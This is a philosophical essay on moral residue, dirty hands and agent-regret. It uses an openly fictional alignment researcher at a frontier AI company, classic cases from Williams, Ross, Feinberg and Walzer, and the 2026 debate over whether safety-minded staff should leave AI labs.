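# Dirty hands, agent-regret and moral residue for people who take part in risky technology projects

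## Taking part in a project one thinks may be catastrophic

A moral remainder, or moral residue, is an appropriate feeling, somebody's claim, or a duty to make amends that remains after a person has acted rightly. A person has dirty hands when doing what is right on balance also involves doing a wrong. Agent-regret is the regret a person feels about an outcome as something he or she did, even without being at fault. Philosophers developed these ideas mainly by considering politicians who order ugly things for good reasons and drivers who kill a child by accident. The ideas apply equally to scientists and engineers who help build a dangerous technology in the hope of making it less dangerous. Some of the physicists who built the atomic bomb were in that position, as are some of the people now building advanced artificial intelligence while believing that it could kill everyone.

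Judith is a fictional researcher, and the figures in her case are invented. She is thirty-one, has a doctorate in machine learning, and believes there is roughly a one in ten chance that advanced AI will kill all or nearly all human beings within a decade. In 2026 she joins a frontier AI company, one that trains the most capable general AI models. She works on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend them to pursue, and her task is to catch models that deceive the staff who test them. She took the job because she expects the company to build its models whether or not she is there, and thinks they will be slightly safer if she is. The company pays her $700,000 a year, half of it in shares that become hers over four years. She used to earn $140,000 at a nonprofit for similar work. She did not move for the higher pay, but she keeps it.

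Her job offers close to the strongest case for joining. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the social-impact careers organisation 80,000 Hours, lists alignment research among the roles that may do most to reduce the risk. This work can also advance the technology, because a model that does what people want is a better product. The guide's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers. It made models easier to control and arguably sped up the field.

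Suppose Judith estimates that her safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe by a thousandth of a percentage point, and that her contribution to the company's speed raises it by a quarter of that. Across 8 billion people, the safety work prevents 80,000 deaths in expectation and the added speed causes 20,000, a net 60,000 deaths prevented. These estimates are guesses, and if she has underestimated her effect on speed by a factor of five, she is doing net harm. But if she is right, what, if anything, should she make of the 20,000 expected deaths?

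### Three verdicts on Judith

Perhaps she should not have joined, either because her estimates were wishful or because no estimate could justify that kind of work. If so, she has done wrong in the ordinary way, ordinary guilt is fitting, and there is no special puzzle about how she should feel.

Perhaps someone who joined a project she thought might be catastrophic was right to join, because she weighed the harm against the good and the good outweighed it, leaving no moral residue. If so, and she lies awake over her choice, her friends should comfort her as they would comfort someone who feels guilty for surviving an accident.

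Or perhaps she was right to join, but her choice still leaves a moral remainder. This might be a feeling that a worse person in her place would lack, a complaint that people outside the company can fairly bring against her, or something she now has to do because of the part she chose to play. Philosophers of dirty hands and moral remainder try to defend this verdict, most famously Michael Walzer in a 1973 essay on political leaders. The subject here is that verdict and the arguments of those who think it unstable.

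The view that Judith was justified in joining but is still left with a debt faces two objections. One critic argues that if she really wronged somebody, then joining was wrong, so this is a case of ordinary guilt and calling it justified only flatters her. Another argues that if joining really was right, nobody can reasonably object to it, and the supposed moral remainder is just a sensitive person's discomfort. A defender of the view has to answer both critics, and answering one often strengthens the other's objection, because the more seriously one takes the wrong she did, the harder it is to maintain that she should have done it.

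### Justification, excuse and the feelings that fit

In *A Plea for Excuses* (1956), the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished two ways people defend themselves when accused of doing something bad. People who offer a justification accept that they did it but deny that it was bad, while people who offer an excuse admit that it was bad but deny full responsibility for it. Austin's example is a dropped tea-tray. "An emotional storm was about to break out" is a justification, since dropping the tray was a way to prevent a scene, whereas "There was a wasp" is an excuse.

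People arguing about AI often shift between excuse and justification. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (writing as So8res, 2026), a long-standing critic of the AI companies, reports the usual defence of their leaders: they cannot stop the train, but they can race more safely than the competition. Taken alone, the first claim is an excuse, a plea that they had no real choice. Combined with the second, it becomes a premise in a justification: somebody will build the technology anyway, so it had better be a careful company. Judith's defence is a justification of this kind. If she had come to think the work harmful but stayed until her shares vested, she would have at best an excuse. 80,000 Hours warns of such "golden handcuffs": pay at these companies is high and often rewards staying, and some people leave later than they think they should.

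A moral remainder after a justified act needs explaining because a justification seems to remove what was bad about the act. An excused act is still bad, so it is easy to see why an excused person might apologise.

How one explains it depends on a second division, between consequentialist and duty-based ethics. Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best expected results. For them, Judith's calculation already included the 20,000 expected deaths, and raising them again afterwards looks like counting them twice. Defenders of duty-based ethics, or deontology, think that some acts are wrong, or at least that there is a strong reason against them, apart from their results. They can say that a stronger reason overrode Judith's duty not to endanger people but did not cancel it, much as someone who breaks a promise because of an urgent errand still owes an apology. But duty-based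 ethics does not guarantee a remainder. Kant, for example, denied that two duties could ever truly conflict.

The difference shows up in replies to the familiar thought that if Judith turned the job down, somebody else would take it. 80,000 Hours first answers in terms of results. A company offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, so if the work is harmful, that person will probably do more harm than the runner-up. It adds that even if the work would get done either way, there is a strong common-sense moral case for not doing it oneself. This second reason concerns what Judith herself does, however little her absence would change.

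Austin's distinction also leaves open whether an act wrongs a particular person. To call an act wrong is to judge it after weighing everything for and against it. To wrong a person is to breach a duty owed to that person in particular, who then has grounds for complaint. If a man takes his neighbour's car without asking, to get a bleeding child to hospital, hardly anyone would call the act wrong. Many would still think he owes the neighbour an explanation and the price of the petrol, and some philosophers conclude that he wronged the neighbour even though the act was right. Others reply that the neighbour had no right to withhold the car in such an emergency, so the man should pay for what he used but did not wrong the neighbour.

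Judith's case is harder than the car case because the 20,000 expected deaths are a tiny added risk to everyone alive, not the deaths of 20,000 identifiable people. Her work also protects those same people by more than it endangers them. If a schoolteacher in Leeds objected, Judith could answer that she had made the teacher safer on the whole. The teacher might reply that nobody gave Judith the authority to make that trade on other people's behalf, and that she was paid $700,000 a year for making it. The verdict depends partly on whether that reply is a real complaint or only a dislike of the arrangement.

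The last distinction is between a feeling that fits and a feeling that is useful. A feeling fits when it represents its object correctly. Fear fits what is dangerous, and guilt fits having done wrong. Whether the feeling does any good is a separate question. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson observe in *The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000) that a cruel joke can be funny even if it would be wrong to laugh. Similarly, if guilt keeps Judith alert to the day when she ought to resign, that is a good reason to want her to feel guilty, but it isn't evidence that she has done anything wrong. Guilt might instead wear her down until she leaves a post where she was doing good. 80,000 Hours lists stress among the drawbacks of these jobs, because a conscientious employee has to keep asking whether the role is harmful. In that case her guilt would be harmful, but it might still fit.

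A consequentialist can therefore welcome Judith's guilt as a safeguard while denying that she has a moral remainder. People who believe in moral remainders make the further claim that her guilt accurately reflects something about what she did.

### Staff, critics and career advice in late 2026

Judith's estimate of one in ten is not unusual in her field. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Most of those surveyed were academics, so the figure is a better guide to the field than to the companies. Evidence from inside the companies comes more from individuals. For example, *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026) quotes the alignment team leader at Anthropic,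 who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

AI companies continue to build the technology. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (2026), Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, charged that these companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks, offer no convincing technical solution, and excuse themselves by saying they are in a race. Some people who take the danger seriously have joined AI companies, and others have left. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, explained a move from a grant-making organisation to Anthropic. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, explained a move from Anthropic to an independent evaluator.

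Published advice is divided too. 80,000 Hours, drawing on three surveys of people it regards as experts, gives its recommendation as "it's complicated". It thinks that a role at a frontier company is the most useful job some readers could do, and that other roles there may be extremely harmful. As a rule of thumb, it advises against work whose main effect is to speed up progress towards transformative AI while nobody knows how to build it safely, except where the reduction in risk probably outweighs the speed. It also warns readers that the people around them may lead them to take the risks less seriously, though it thinks a complete change of view unlikely, and it tells them to be willing to leave. The guide was last substantially updated in August 2024, when it still described powerful general AI as arriving "potentially in the next few decades". Someone deciding now may have much less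 time to correct a mistake.

By the autumn of 2026 some advisers had become blunter. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) granted that staff have real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources the public lacks. He urged them to leave anyway because he judged that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough and sometimes gives way to shipping the next model.

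Scott Alexander wrote an essay against what he named SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"), the view that worried employees should quit and speak out even if the race goes on without them. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) reconstructs Alexander as arguing that a worldwide pause would be best but will probably not happen. Without a pause, the argument goes, much of the remaining hope lies with companies that care about alignment, and a campaign to get the people who care to leave those companies would throw that hope away. Mowshowitz thinks this fallback is Alexander's strongest point. He replies that he expects resignations, within reason, to help even if no pause comes, though he is unsure. He also argues that someone helping to build a thing that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

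Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, raised a different objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He argued that if one side can justify racing ahead because it believes it is the careful side, every rival that believes the same about itself can too. He thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way. This objection applies more directly to a company's decision to race than to one researcher's decision to work on catching deceptive models, but it applies to Judith to the extent that her presence helps the company win.

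The two camps also disagree about what joining resembles. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander compared it to supporting the lesser evil in a contest already under way. War is evil, he wrote, but he would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. Pace instead compared it to joining a militia that plans to overthrow the Mexican government before the drug cartels can, and promises to restore democracy afterwards. Ukraine's soldiers are resisting a danger that others created, whereas the militia is a second danger of the same kind. Which comparison suits Judith depends on whether her company mainly restrains the race or mainly adds another competitor. She can be quite unsure which it does while holding a firm opinion about her own work.

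Either way, the soldier example is telling, because one can think a soldier right to fight and still expect the killing to weigh on him. Alexander's case for staying at a company is compatible with the same thought about its staff. This is mostly missing from the career debate, which is about whether to go or stay. So8res comes closest to discussing it. He is unsure whether it can be moral to build a technology that threatens everyone's life on the ground that one will do it more safely than a competitor, but he is confident that whoever does so takes on an even greater responsibility to change the circumstances that seem to require it. He was writing about people who lead such companies, and it is unsettled how much of that responsibility falls on a salaried researcher like Judith.

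## How a right action can leave a moral remainder

Anyone who thinks Judith was right to join but still has something to answer for must believe that a duty can be outweighed by a stronger reason without disappearing. Philosophers who defend this usually start from *Ethical Consistency* (1965), by the English philosopher Bernard Williams. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), he thought ethical life was too untidy for any systematic theory to capture. He complained that his colleagues had neglected the emotions, and he thought that whether people are admirable depends a good deal on what they feel in various circumstances.

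### Why a defeated duty can survive

Williams argues by comparing conflicting beliefs with conflicting desires. Suppose a woman believes that her brother is in Lisbon and that the man at the next table in a London restaurant is her brother. Once she notices that both can't be true, each belief becomes evidence against the other. If she concludes that the man is a stranger, she has corrected a mistake, and nothing remains of the belief she gave up. Now suppose she wants a job in Lisbon and wants to live near her mother in London. Learning that she can't have both gives her no reason to think either desire was a mistake. If she takes the job, her wish to be near her mother may persist as regret, or lead her to visit every other weekend.

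Williams held that conflicts of duty are like conflicts of desire in this respect. One of his examples is Agamemnon, who must sacrifice his daughter before a goddess will let his fleet leave Aulis. In *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, Beirlaen (2011) reconstructs the case as a conflict between Agamemnon's duty as a commander to further the expedition and his duty as a father not to kill his daughter. Without the goddess he could have fulfilled both, so his principles do not contradict each other and he has no error to correct. Whichever duty he fulfills, he has no reason to conclude that the other was an illusion.

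Williams distinguished two uses of "ought" to answer the objection that "I ought to spare her" is itself a belief, so one of Agamemnon's two beliefs must be false. In the first use, someone deliberating asks "What ought I to do?" and needs a single answer. In the second, "ought" expresses a claim that bears on the answer, such as a daughter's claim on her father. A person can decide against such a claim without denying that it exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams*, he argued in another paper that rationality requires people to think that conflicts of belief can ultimately be eliminated, but not that ethical conflicts can.

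Keeping both duties also raises a problem of logic. If Agamemnon ought to do A and ought to do B, it seems to follow that he ought to do both. But he cannot do both, and if "ought" implies "can", it is false that he ought to. Williams avoided the contradiction by rejecting the first step. On his view, a person can have a duty to do each of two things without having a duty to do both. Beirlaen thinks this also blocks inferences we should keep. Suppose the law requires Smith to fight or do alternative service, and his pacifism requires him not to fight. He should conclude that he ought to do the alternative service, but he can reach that conclusion only by combining the two duties. Beirlaen would therefore let people combine duties whenever they can fulfil both, which allows Smith's inference and still blocks the contradiction.

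A person can believe in moral remainders without believing that anyone is ever required, all things considered, to do two incompatible things. The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross thought that an adequate moral theory should exclude such dilemmas. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he nevertheless held that someone who rightly breaks a promise in order to relieve another person's distress will feel "not indeed shame or repentance, but certainly compunction", and has a duty to make it up somehow to the person to whom they made the promise.

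Ross's point depends on the difference between overriding a duty and cancelling it. Suppose Ana has promised to help Ben move house on Saturday. If Ben hires movers and tells her not to come, he has cancelled her duty, and she owes him no explanation for staying home. If her father has a stroke that morning, her duty to go to the hospital overrides her duty to Ben, but she should still ring Ben and perhaps give up another Saturday to help him unpack.

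The American logician Ruth Barcan Marcus went further than Ross. In *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980), she argued that genuine dilemmas exist and do not show a moral code to be inconsistent. Greenspan (1983) illustrates her view with a doctor whose two patients need him equally. He ought to save each but cannot save both, and the conflict does not come from uncertainty about which one to save. Marcus counted rules as consistent if people could always obey all of them in some possible world, so the rule that doctors should save their patients is still consistent by her definition. She thought guilt is appropriate whichever patient the doctor saves, and that people have a duty to arrange their lives and institutions so that such conflicts arise less often.

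### A feeling, a complaint and a duty

The feeling, the complaint and the duty that can make up a moral remainder often occur together, so it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of another, but each can occur alone.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* uses Edmund Santurri's case of an army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg to save his life but does not have enough anaesthetic. She will feel intense regret at the pain she caused, and it would be strange if she did not. But the soldier has no complaint against her, and she owes him no compensation.

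A right action can leave a duty behind even when there is no reason to feel bad about it and nobody has grounds for complaint. Williams, in *Politics and Moral Character* (1978), considers someone who breaks a routine promise to save a drowning child. He writes that it would be "utterly unreasonable" for the rescuer to feel uneasy about it afterwards, and that the person who was promised could not acceptably complain after hearing what happened. But the rescuer still has to explain to that person why the promise was broken.

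A complaint on its own is harder to find, because complaints usually create duties. Suppose that in 1943 a ministry lied to some villagers to get them out of their homes quickly, for a good military reason. Eighty years later, the officials who chose to lie are dead, so nobody is left who should feel guilty. The ministry has explained, apologised and paid compensation, and has no remaining duty to the villagers. A surviving villager can still correctly say that the ministry wronged her. Readers who think that a full apology ends a complaint will reject this example, and will probably doubt that complaints ever occur alone.

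Judith might likewise owe the schoolteacher in Leeds an honest account of her work without having wronged the teacher. If Judith lies awake over her choice, that does not show that the teacher has a complaint against her.

### A broken lunch date and a lie

Suppose Ana is on her way to lunch with Ben when she stops to pull a child out of a canal. Williams thinks a case like this leaves room for unease only if Ana doubts that she did the right thing. If she worries that she wronged Ben, it is because she wonders whether the child was really drowning. Ross might allow her a little compunction even if she has no doubts. Both think she owes Ben an explanation.

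Suppose a minister needs one more vote for a clean-water bill that will save several hundred lives. She gets it by falsely assuring a colleague that the hospital in his district will stay open. No honest method would have worked, and she knows it. When the truth comes out, the colleague may understand why she lied, and may even admit that he would have done the same. Williams says of such victims that it is "foolish to say, even then, that they have no right to complain". The minister still lied to her colleague and used him, even though the bill succeeded.

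Williams accepts, up to a point, the objection that the colleague chose a trade in which people bluff. He calls this "Truman's kitchen-heat principle" and accepts it because anyone who understands politics expects a certain roughness. But even politicians sometimes get worse treatment than they could reasonably have expected, and the patients who relied on the hospital never went into politics.

Williams explains the remainder in such cases in terms of rights. Politicians usually justify their actions by the consequences, but those actions often override somebody's right. He thinks the moral loss is larger when consequences override a right than when one consequence overrides another, because part of the point of a right is that good consequences cannot simply override it. A city that builds a bridge instead of a clinic has chosen one benefit over another. If it also seizes a family's house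 to make room for the bridge, it has done something to that family in particular, even if the bridge is worth it. Williams does not treat rights as absolute, and he says that if every right had to be absolute, one could plausibly conclude that there are no rights at all.

He also warns about expected value, the size of a benefit multiplied by its probability. When the possible benefit is very large, even a small chance of it can seem to justify a great deal, and a politician may violate people's rights for that small chance. Judith reasoned this way when she multiplied a tiny reduction in risk by the population of the world.

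But rights alone do not explain why the colleague can complain and Ben cannot. Ana had promised Ben lunch, so he had a right to her company, and the rescue overrode it. Perhaps people make such promises on the understanding that an emergency releases them, in which case Ben never had a right to her company while a child was drowning. That is hard to reconcile with Williams's claim that the promise still has some force. Alternatively, the difference may be that Ana did not use Ben. His waiting at the restaurant did nothing to save the child, whereas the bill passed because the colleague believed a lie. This explanation fits Williams's examples better, since most involve people whom a politician has misled, bullied, let down or used. It gives less support to a complaint by the teacher in Leeds, because the added risk to the teacher is a side effect of Judith's work and does not help her achieve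 anything.

### The cabin in the storm

In *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (1978), the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg described the best-known case of a justified act that leaves a debt. A blizzard catches a hiker in the mountains. He finds a locked cabin, breaks a window to get in, and survives for three days by eating the owner's food and burning the furniture. Feinberg thought the hiker was justified in doing all of this but still infringed the owner's rights and owes the owner compensation.

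The hiker's debt is supposed to be evidence that he infringed the owner's property rights, because if those rights had lapsed when the storm began, it would be hard to see why he should pay for the furniture. But he may owe the money simply because it would be unfair to leave a stranger with the cost of saving his life. Or the owner's right may always have included an exception that lets people in mortal danger use the cabin if they pay. In either case the money is more like a price than redress for an infringement.

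The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Simon Blackburn's case of a coach who rightly picks Agnes for the team instead of Belinda, and afterwards talks to Belinda, encourages her and gives her tips. The coach has not infringed any of Belinda's rights, and makes these gentler amends only out of decency.

The cabin case is also weak evidence that guilt can be appropriate after a right action. Szigeti uses a variant in *Sentimentalism and Moral Dilemmas* to explain the view that there are no moral dilemmas. A man breaks into his neighbour's flat because it is the only way to get life-saving medicine for a guest. On this view, he can appropriately regret having had to break in, but guilt would be out of place because the break-in was clearly justified.

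One way to test whether the hiker has wronged the cabin's owner is to ask what he should write in the note he leaves with the money. Thanks would be about as fitting as an apology, which suggests that the owner is as much an unwitting benefactor as a victim. By contrast, the minister could hardly thank her colleague for having been deceived.

### Does fitting guilt show that someone did wrong?

Many defenders of moral remainders argue that if guilt is appropriate after a choice, the choice was wrong. Nair (2015) sets out the argument in *Moral dilemmas*. Guilt is appropriate only for people who ought to have done otherwise, and after some hard choices it is appropriate whatever the person chose, so those choices were genuine dilemmas. The usual illustration is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who in occupied France had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother, who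 had no other consolation. On this argument, if guilt would have been appropriate whichever he chose, he would have done wrong in both cases.

McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, replies that the feeling may only be regret. Regret is appropriate whenever something good has been lost or something bad has happened, even if nobody could have prevented it. The student can regret that he had to make this choice and still not think he chose wrongly. The intensity of his feeling doesn't show that it is remorse, because regret can be just as intense. Remorse differs from regret because it includes the belief that one has done wrong. McConnell therefore argues that insisting on remorse begs the question, since one would already have to know that the student did wrong to know that remorse is appropriate. Earl Conee, in *Against Moral Dilemmas* (1982), also objects that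 the argument from remorse is circular.

Szigeti doubts that closer observation of people's feelings could settle the matter. Emotions represent the world, so they can also misrepresent it. Even if people in the student's position felt exactly what wrongdoers feel, the feeling might be mistaken. If they felt something milder, stress might have distorted what should have been guilt.

Philippa Foot argued in *Moral Realism and Moral Dilemma* (1983) that feeling guilty does not show that people have done anything wrong, or even that they think they have. Some people, for example, feel guilty when they give away a dead relative's belongings. McConnell's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another case. Bill is driving carefully when a seven-year-old boy on a sled slides under his car and dies. Bill could not have seen him coming. His guilt is not warranted, but most people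 understand it, and it is hard to imagine a man in his place calmly saying that he had nothing to feel guilty about.

If this is right, guilt can be irrational and still speak well of the person who feels it. A mother who cannot sit still during her son's routine operation shows how much she loves him, even though her worry does not make the operation more dangerous. The encyclopedia entry also offers a psychological explanation. It describes moral emotions as fast, automatic reactions, probably products of evolution, that people tend to feel whenever they break what is normally a moral rule, whether or not they had good reason to. On this account, the minister would feel guilty about lying even if her colleague had no complaint. *How Should One Feel?* (2002), a dissertation on emotions after moral dilemmas, goes further and argues that a truly admirable agent would not have such feelings.

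Defenders have several replies. Patricia Greenspan loosens the tie between guilt and fault. People sometimes feel guilty without judging that they were at fault, and in *Guilt and Virtue* (1994), Greenspan argues that after a dilemma even perfect virtue would seem to require guilt. She also holds that guilt and blame towards others need different justifications. Judith might then be right to reproach herself for something her friends would be wrong to blame her for. The drawback is that if guilt can be appropriate without wrongdoing, nobody can use it as proof of wrongdoing.

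Cholbi (2016), in *The denial of moral dilemmas as a regulative ideal*, gives defenders some help by objecting to one reason critics sometimes give for calling guilt after a right choice rational, which is that it moves people to make amends or to reform the institutions that forced the choice on them. He answers that this is the wrong kind of reason, because it shows only that the guilt is useful. But he too denies that the guilt shows wrongdoing. He thinks that people who deliberate are committed to the ideal that every moral conflict has a solution, and that their self-reproach reflects the worry that they may have fallen short of that ideal.

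According to the encyclopedia entry, Lisa Tessman holds that some moral requirements are non-negotiable, meaning that violating them imposes a loss that nobody should have to bear and that no benefit can offset. If two such requirements conflict, the agent will fail morally whatever he or she does. This view gives the moral remainder a firm basis, but it also makes it harder to say that the agent acted rightly.

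A more modest defence relies on the difference between acting wrongly and wronging someone. McConnell's charge of circularity assumes that remorse is appropriate only for someone who made the wrong choice, all things considered. But if the minister's duty to her colleague remained in force even though it was overridden, she breached it, and she could be right to feel guilty about that without it following that she should have let the bill fail. This makes guilt consistent with a right choice, but it does not yet answer the charge of circularity, because the defender still needs a reason other than the guilt to think that the duty remained in force.

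The victim's complaint is a better reason to believe in a moral remainder than the feeling is. If the colleague had suffered only a loss, the minister would owe him no more than any sympathetic acquaintance would. Yet he can demand an answer from her in particular, whereas the medic's patient can't demand one from the medic. A critic can reply that her apology is only a sensible way to repair trust, and that refusing to apologise would be a new offence rather than evidence of an old one. But that does not explain why the colleague would be entitled to resent the lie before she had a chance to apologise. His complaint is persuasive because she deceived him. Judith has deceived nobody, so a complaint against her would need some other basis.

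## Walzer's problem of dirty hands

The minister who lied to pass her clean-water bill resembles two politicians whom the American political theorist Michael Walzer invented for the best-known modern essay on dirty hands. *Political Action* (Walzer, 1973) discusses a dispute about whether anyone ever has to choose between two wrong courses of action. Thomas Nagel thought this could happen when the only way to prevent a disaster was to break an important moral principle. R. B. Brandt thought careful calculation would always show that one course was right, or that it did not matter which one a person took. R. M. Hare explained how people could mistakenly believe they faced such a dilemma. The principles they learned as children can conflict with what they conclude on further reflection, but those conclusions settle what they should do.

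Walzer thought the dilemma was real, but he did not want politicians who always stuck to the principle. He held that an act of government can be "exactly the right thing to do in utilitarian terms" and still leave the person who does it guilty of a moral wrong. He took the name of the problem from Jean-Paul Sartre's play *Dirty Hands*, in which the Communist leader Hoerderer asks, "Do you think you can govern innocently?" Walzer answered no. He thought the problem arose most dramatically in politics, though he accepted that people could get dirty hands in private life too.

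### The ward boss and the bombs

In Walzer's first case, an honest candidate can win an important election only by making a deal with a dishonest ward boss, who wants school construction contracts over the next four years. The candidate puts off his aides whenever they bring it up. Walzer does not find his reluctance very interesting if the only reason for it is that the boss makes him feel unclean. But he may have better reasons. Some people support him because they believe he would never make such a deal. He may suspect that he cares more about winning than about the cause, or fear that deals like this will stop him achieving anything worthwhile later. Or he may simply think the deal is dishonest.

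His supporters admire these scruples and hope he will overcome them. Walzer adds that they want this candidate in particular to make the deal, because he knows it is wrong.

In the second case, a politician wins office by promising to end a long colonial war that he has always opposed. He goes to the colonial capital to negotiate with the rebels and finds the city in the middle of a terrorist campaign. Bombs hidden in apartment buildings will go off within twenty-four hours, and a captured rebel leader probably knows where they are. The politician believes torture is always wrong, and often said so while running for office. He orders the man tortured anyway, to save the people in the buildings.

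Walzer compares the politician who orders torture with St. Augustine's melancholy soldier, who knows that his war is just and that killing is still terrible. Augustine did not think it was wrong to kill in a just war, so he expected only sadness from a good soldier. Walzer expects more than sadness from the politician, who believes that torture is wrong. In Walzer's view, the politician has committed "a moral crime" and will not only feel guilty but also believe, correctly, that he is guilty. His willingness to acknowledge his guilt is "the only evidence he can offer us" that he is good enough for politics but not too good for it.

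The torture case supports this better than the ward-boss case because the prisoner has an obvious complaint. Walzer notes that the prisoner may even have opposed the bombings, and that he does not deserve torture whether or not he deserves punishment. It is harder to say whom the candidate wrongs, though taxpayers and honest builders might object.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, Walzer later came to think that dirty hands were justified only in something like a "supreme emergency", when the survival of a whole community is at stake. Neither of his original cases comes close to meeting this standard. His main example of such an emergency was Britain facing a possible Nazi victory early in the Second World War.

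### Three utilitarian replies

A utilitarian would say that both men made a hard decision correctly and have nothing to feel guilty about. Walzer considers three ways to defend this view.

The simplest way to avoid the problem of dirty hands is to judge each choice entirely by its own circumstances, considering the options, what the politician knows, and the likely results. On this view, a politician who weighs these carefully and in good faith may make a serious mistake, but he cannot commit a crime. Walzer replies that nobody lives this way. People share moral rules with those around them, and they have to explain themselves when they break one.

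A utilitarian can accept rules as guidelines that summarise past experience. On this view, the rule against torture is like a doctor's rule against prescribing two drugs together. It is right nearly every time, and breaking it calls for extra care, but a specialist who breaks it for a good reason has nothing to apologise for and might even be proud of her judgment.

Walzer answers that people who break moral rules rarely feel proud, and that they defend themselves as if the rules had an authority of their own. His example is Hamlet's line to his mother, "I must be cruel only to be kind." "I must be cruel" is an excuse, since it admits a fault and suggests that Hamlet has no choice. "Only to be kind" is a justification, but it does not let him deny that he was cruel. This is good evidence of what people believe about moral rules, but weaker evidence that they are right, because a utilitarian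 can say that they believe it only because of how their parents taught them.

Hare builds on that thought in his reply. He argues that if people broke moral rules whenever their calculations favoured it, they would often miscalculate, with terrible results. In his view, it is therefore better for them to value the rules somewhat more than the rules deserve, and to feel guilty about breaking them even when they are right to do so and so are not actually guilty. Hare says that a person who felt no guilt "would not be such a good man".

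In his objection, Walzer imagines a philosopher explaining Hare's theory to the politician who ordered the torture. If the politician rejects the theory, he will go on feeling guilty because he thinks he did wrong. If he accepts it, he will conclude that he did nothing wrong, and his useful guilt will probably fade. Walzer allows that some people might keep a "superstitious anxiety", but he thinks that the more fully people accept the theory, the less guilt they will feel. He also points out that the theory encourages innocent people to suffer for the general good. If the politician really is innocent, his friends ought to help him stop feeling guilty.

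This shows that Hare's theory is awkward to teach, but not that it is false. A utilitarian could accept that politicians are better off not believing it, but would then have to be somewhat less candid with them. Similarly, if Judith's friends think she did nothing wrong by joining the company, but that guilt makes her more vigilant there, they have a reason not to tell her what they think.

### The firing squad

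Walzer distinguishes guilt that we should relieve from guilt that we should not, using the example of a firing squad in which some rifles are loaded with blanks. The men do not know who has live ammunition, so none of them can be sure that he killed anyone. If the execution is not wrong, they may still feel guilty because the inhibition against killing is so strong. Walzer thinks that in that case we should be glad if the blanks make them feel better, since fewer innocent men will suffer.

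Now suppose that one of the men correctly believes the prisoner is innocent but joins the squad anyway for some overriding political or moral reason. Walzer concludes that if the man takes comfort in the chance that his rifle held a blank, he never took the prisoner's innocence seriously. If he did take it seriously, he will know that he is guilty, even if he had good reasons to take part. He agreed to help kill an innocent man, whichever rifle he was holding.

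A large organisation can give its staff the same comfort without anyone intending it. If Judith stops worrying about having sped up the company's models only because nobody can tell whose work made the difference, by Walzer's test she never seriously believed that helping to speed them up was wrong.

The example cannot prove that justified acts leave people guilty, because in the second version Walzer asks readers to assume that the execution is wrong and that the man has an overriding reason to join in. A utilitarian would reply that if the reason is overriding, joining the squad is not wrong. The example does show that a person's guilt can depend on a moral belief, and that someone who wants to remove the guilt has to argue against the belief.

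### Glory, suffering and punishment

If the politician is guilty, what should happen to him? Walzer compares three answers, from Niccolò Machiavelli, Max Weber and Albert Camus.

Machiavelli wrote that a ruler must learn "how not to be good". In his examples, Romulus murders his brother to found Rome and Numa lies to the people. Walzer takes Machiavelli to mean that cruelty is always bad, and that results show only whether a ruler used it well. Some readers think Machiavelli meant that good results make such acts right, but Walzer objects that a ruler would then only have to learn a more complicated way of being good. A ruler who succeeds wins power and glory, but his good intentions earn him nothing if he fails. Walzer complains that we never learn what such a ruler thinks of himself.

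In the lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber argued that politics depends on violence, and that anyone who enters politics puts his soul at risk. On Walzer's reading, Weber's hero knowingly does bad in order to do good, gives up his soul, and suffers inwardly ever after. Walzer calls him a "suffering servant" and does not entirely trust him. The hero sends other people to their deaths and tells everyone how much he suffers for it, but he alone decides how much that is. Walzer says that we suspect him of masochism or hypocrisy, and that "while we are often wrong, we are not always wrong".

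Walzer prefers the answer he finds in Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, about terrorists in tsarist Russia who kill, accept execution as the penalty, and die happy. He thinks this is an exaggerated version of a sensible doctrine, which he connects with Catholic teaching. Under this doctrine, a politician with dirty hands has committed a particular crime and owes a particular penalty, and his hands are clean again once he has undergone it. In a footnote, Walzer cites a milder precedent from the fourth century, when Basil the Great suggested that soldiers who had killed in war should perhaps abstain from communion for three years.

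This answer appeals to Walzer because deciding on a penalty requires looking closely at the crime. The candidate should presumably be punished less severely than the man who ordered the torture, and a politician who tortured more people than he needed to should be punished more severely. Weber's hero can go on committing crimes for as long as he can bear the suffering, but Walzer thinks the limit should be what the rest of us can bear.

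Nobody has the job of punishing politicians who break moral rules for reasons of state, whereas people who break the law on moral grounds can expect the state to punish them. The only authority Walzer can think of is a priest hearing confession. He never says what penalty either of his politicians should face. He ends by saying that the public must punish such politicians, that it will get its own hands dirty in doing so, and that it must then find a way to bear a penalty itself.

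Walzer's claim that we would punish the politician for the same reasons we punish anyone else also raises a difficulty. One common reason is to deter people from doing the same thing, but the candidate's supporters would want the next candidate to make the deal too. Another is that the wrongdoer should have chosen differently, which Walzer denies in this case.

### Can an act be right and wrong?

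Walzer asks how it can be wrong to do what is right. He answers that a rule we override still stands, so we know we have done something wrong even if it was the best thing to do. This sounds like a contradiction to many philosophers.

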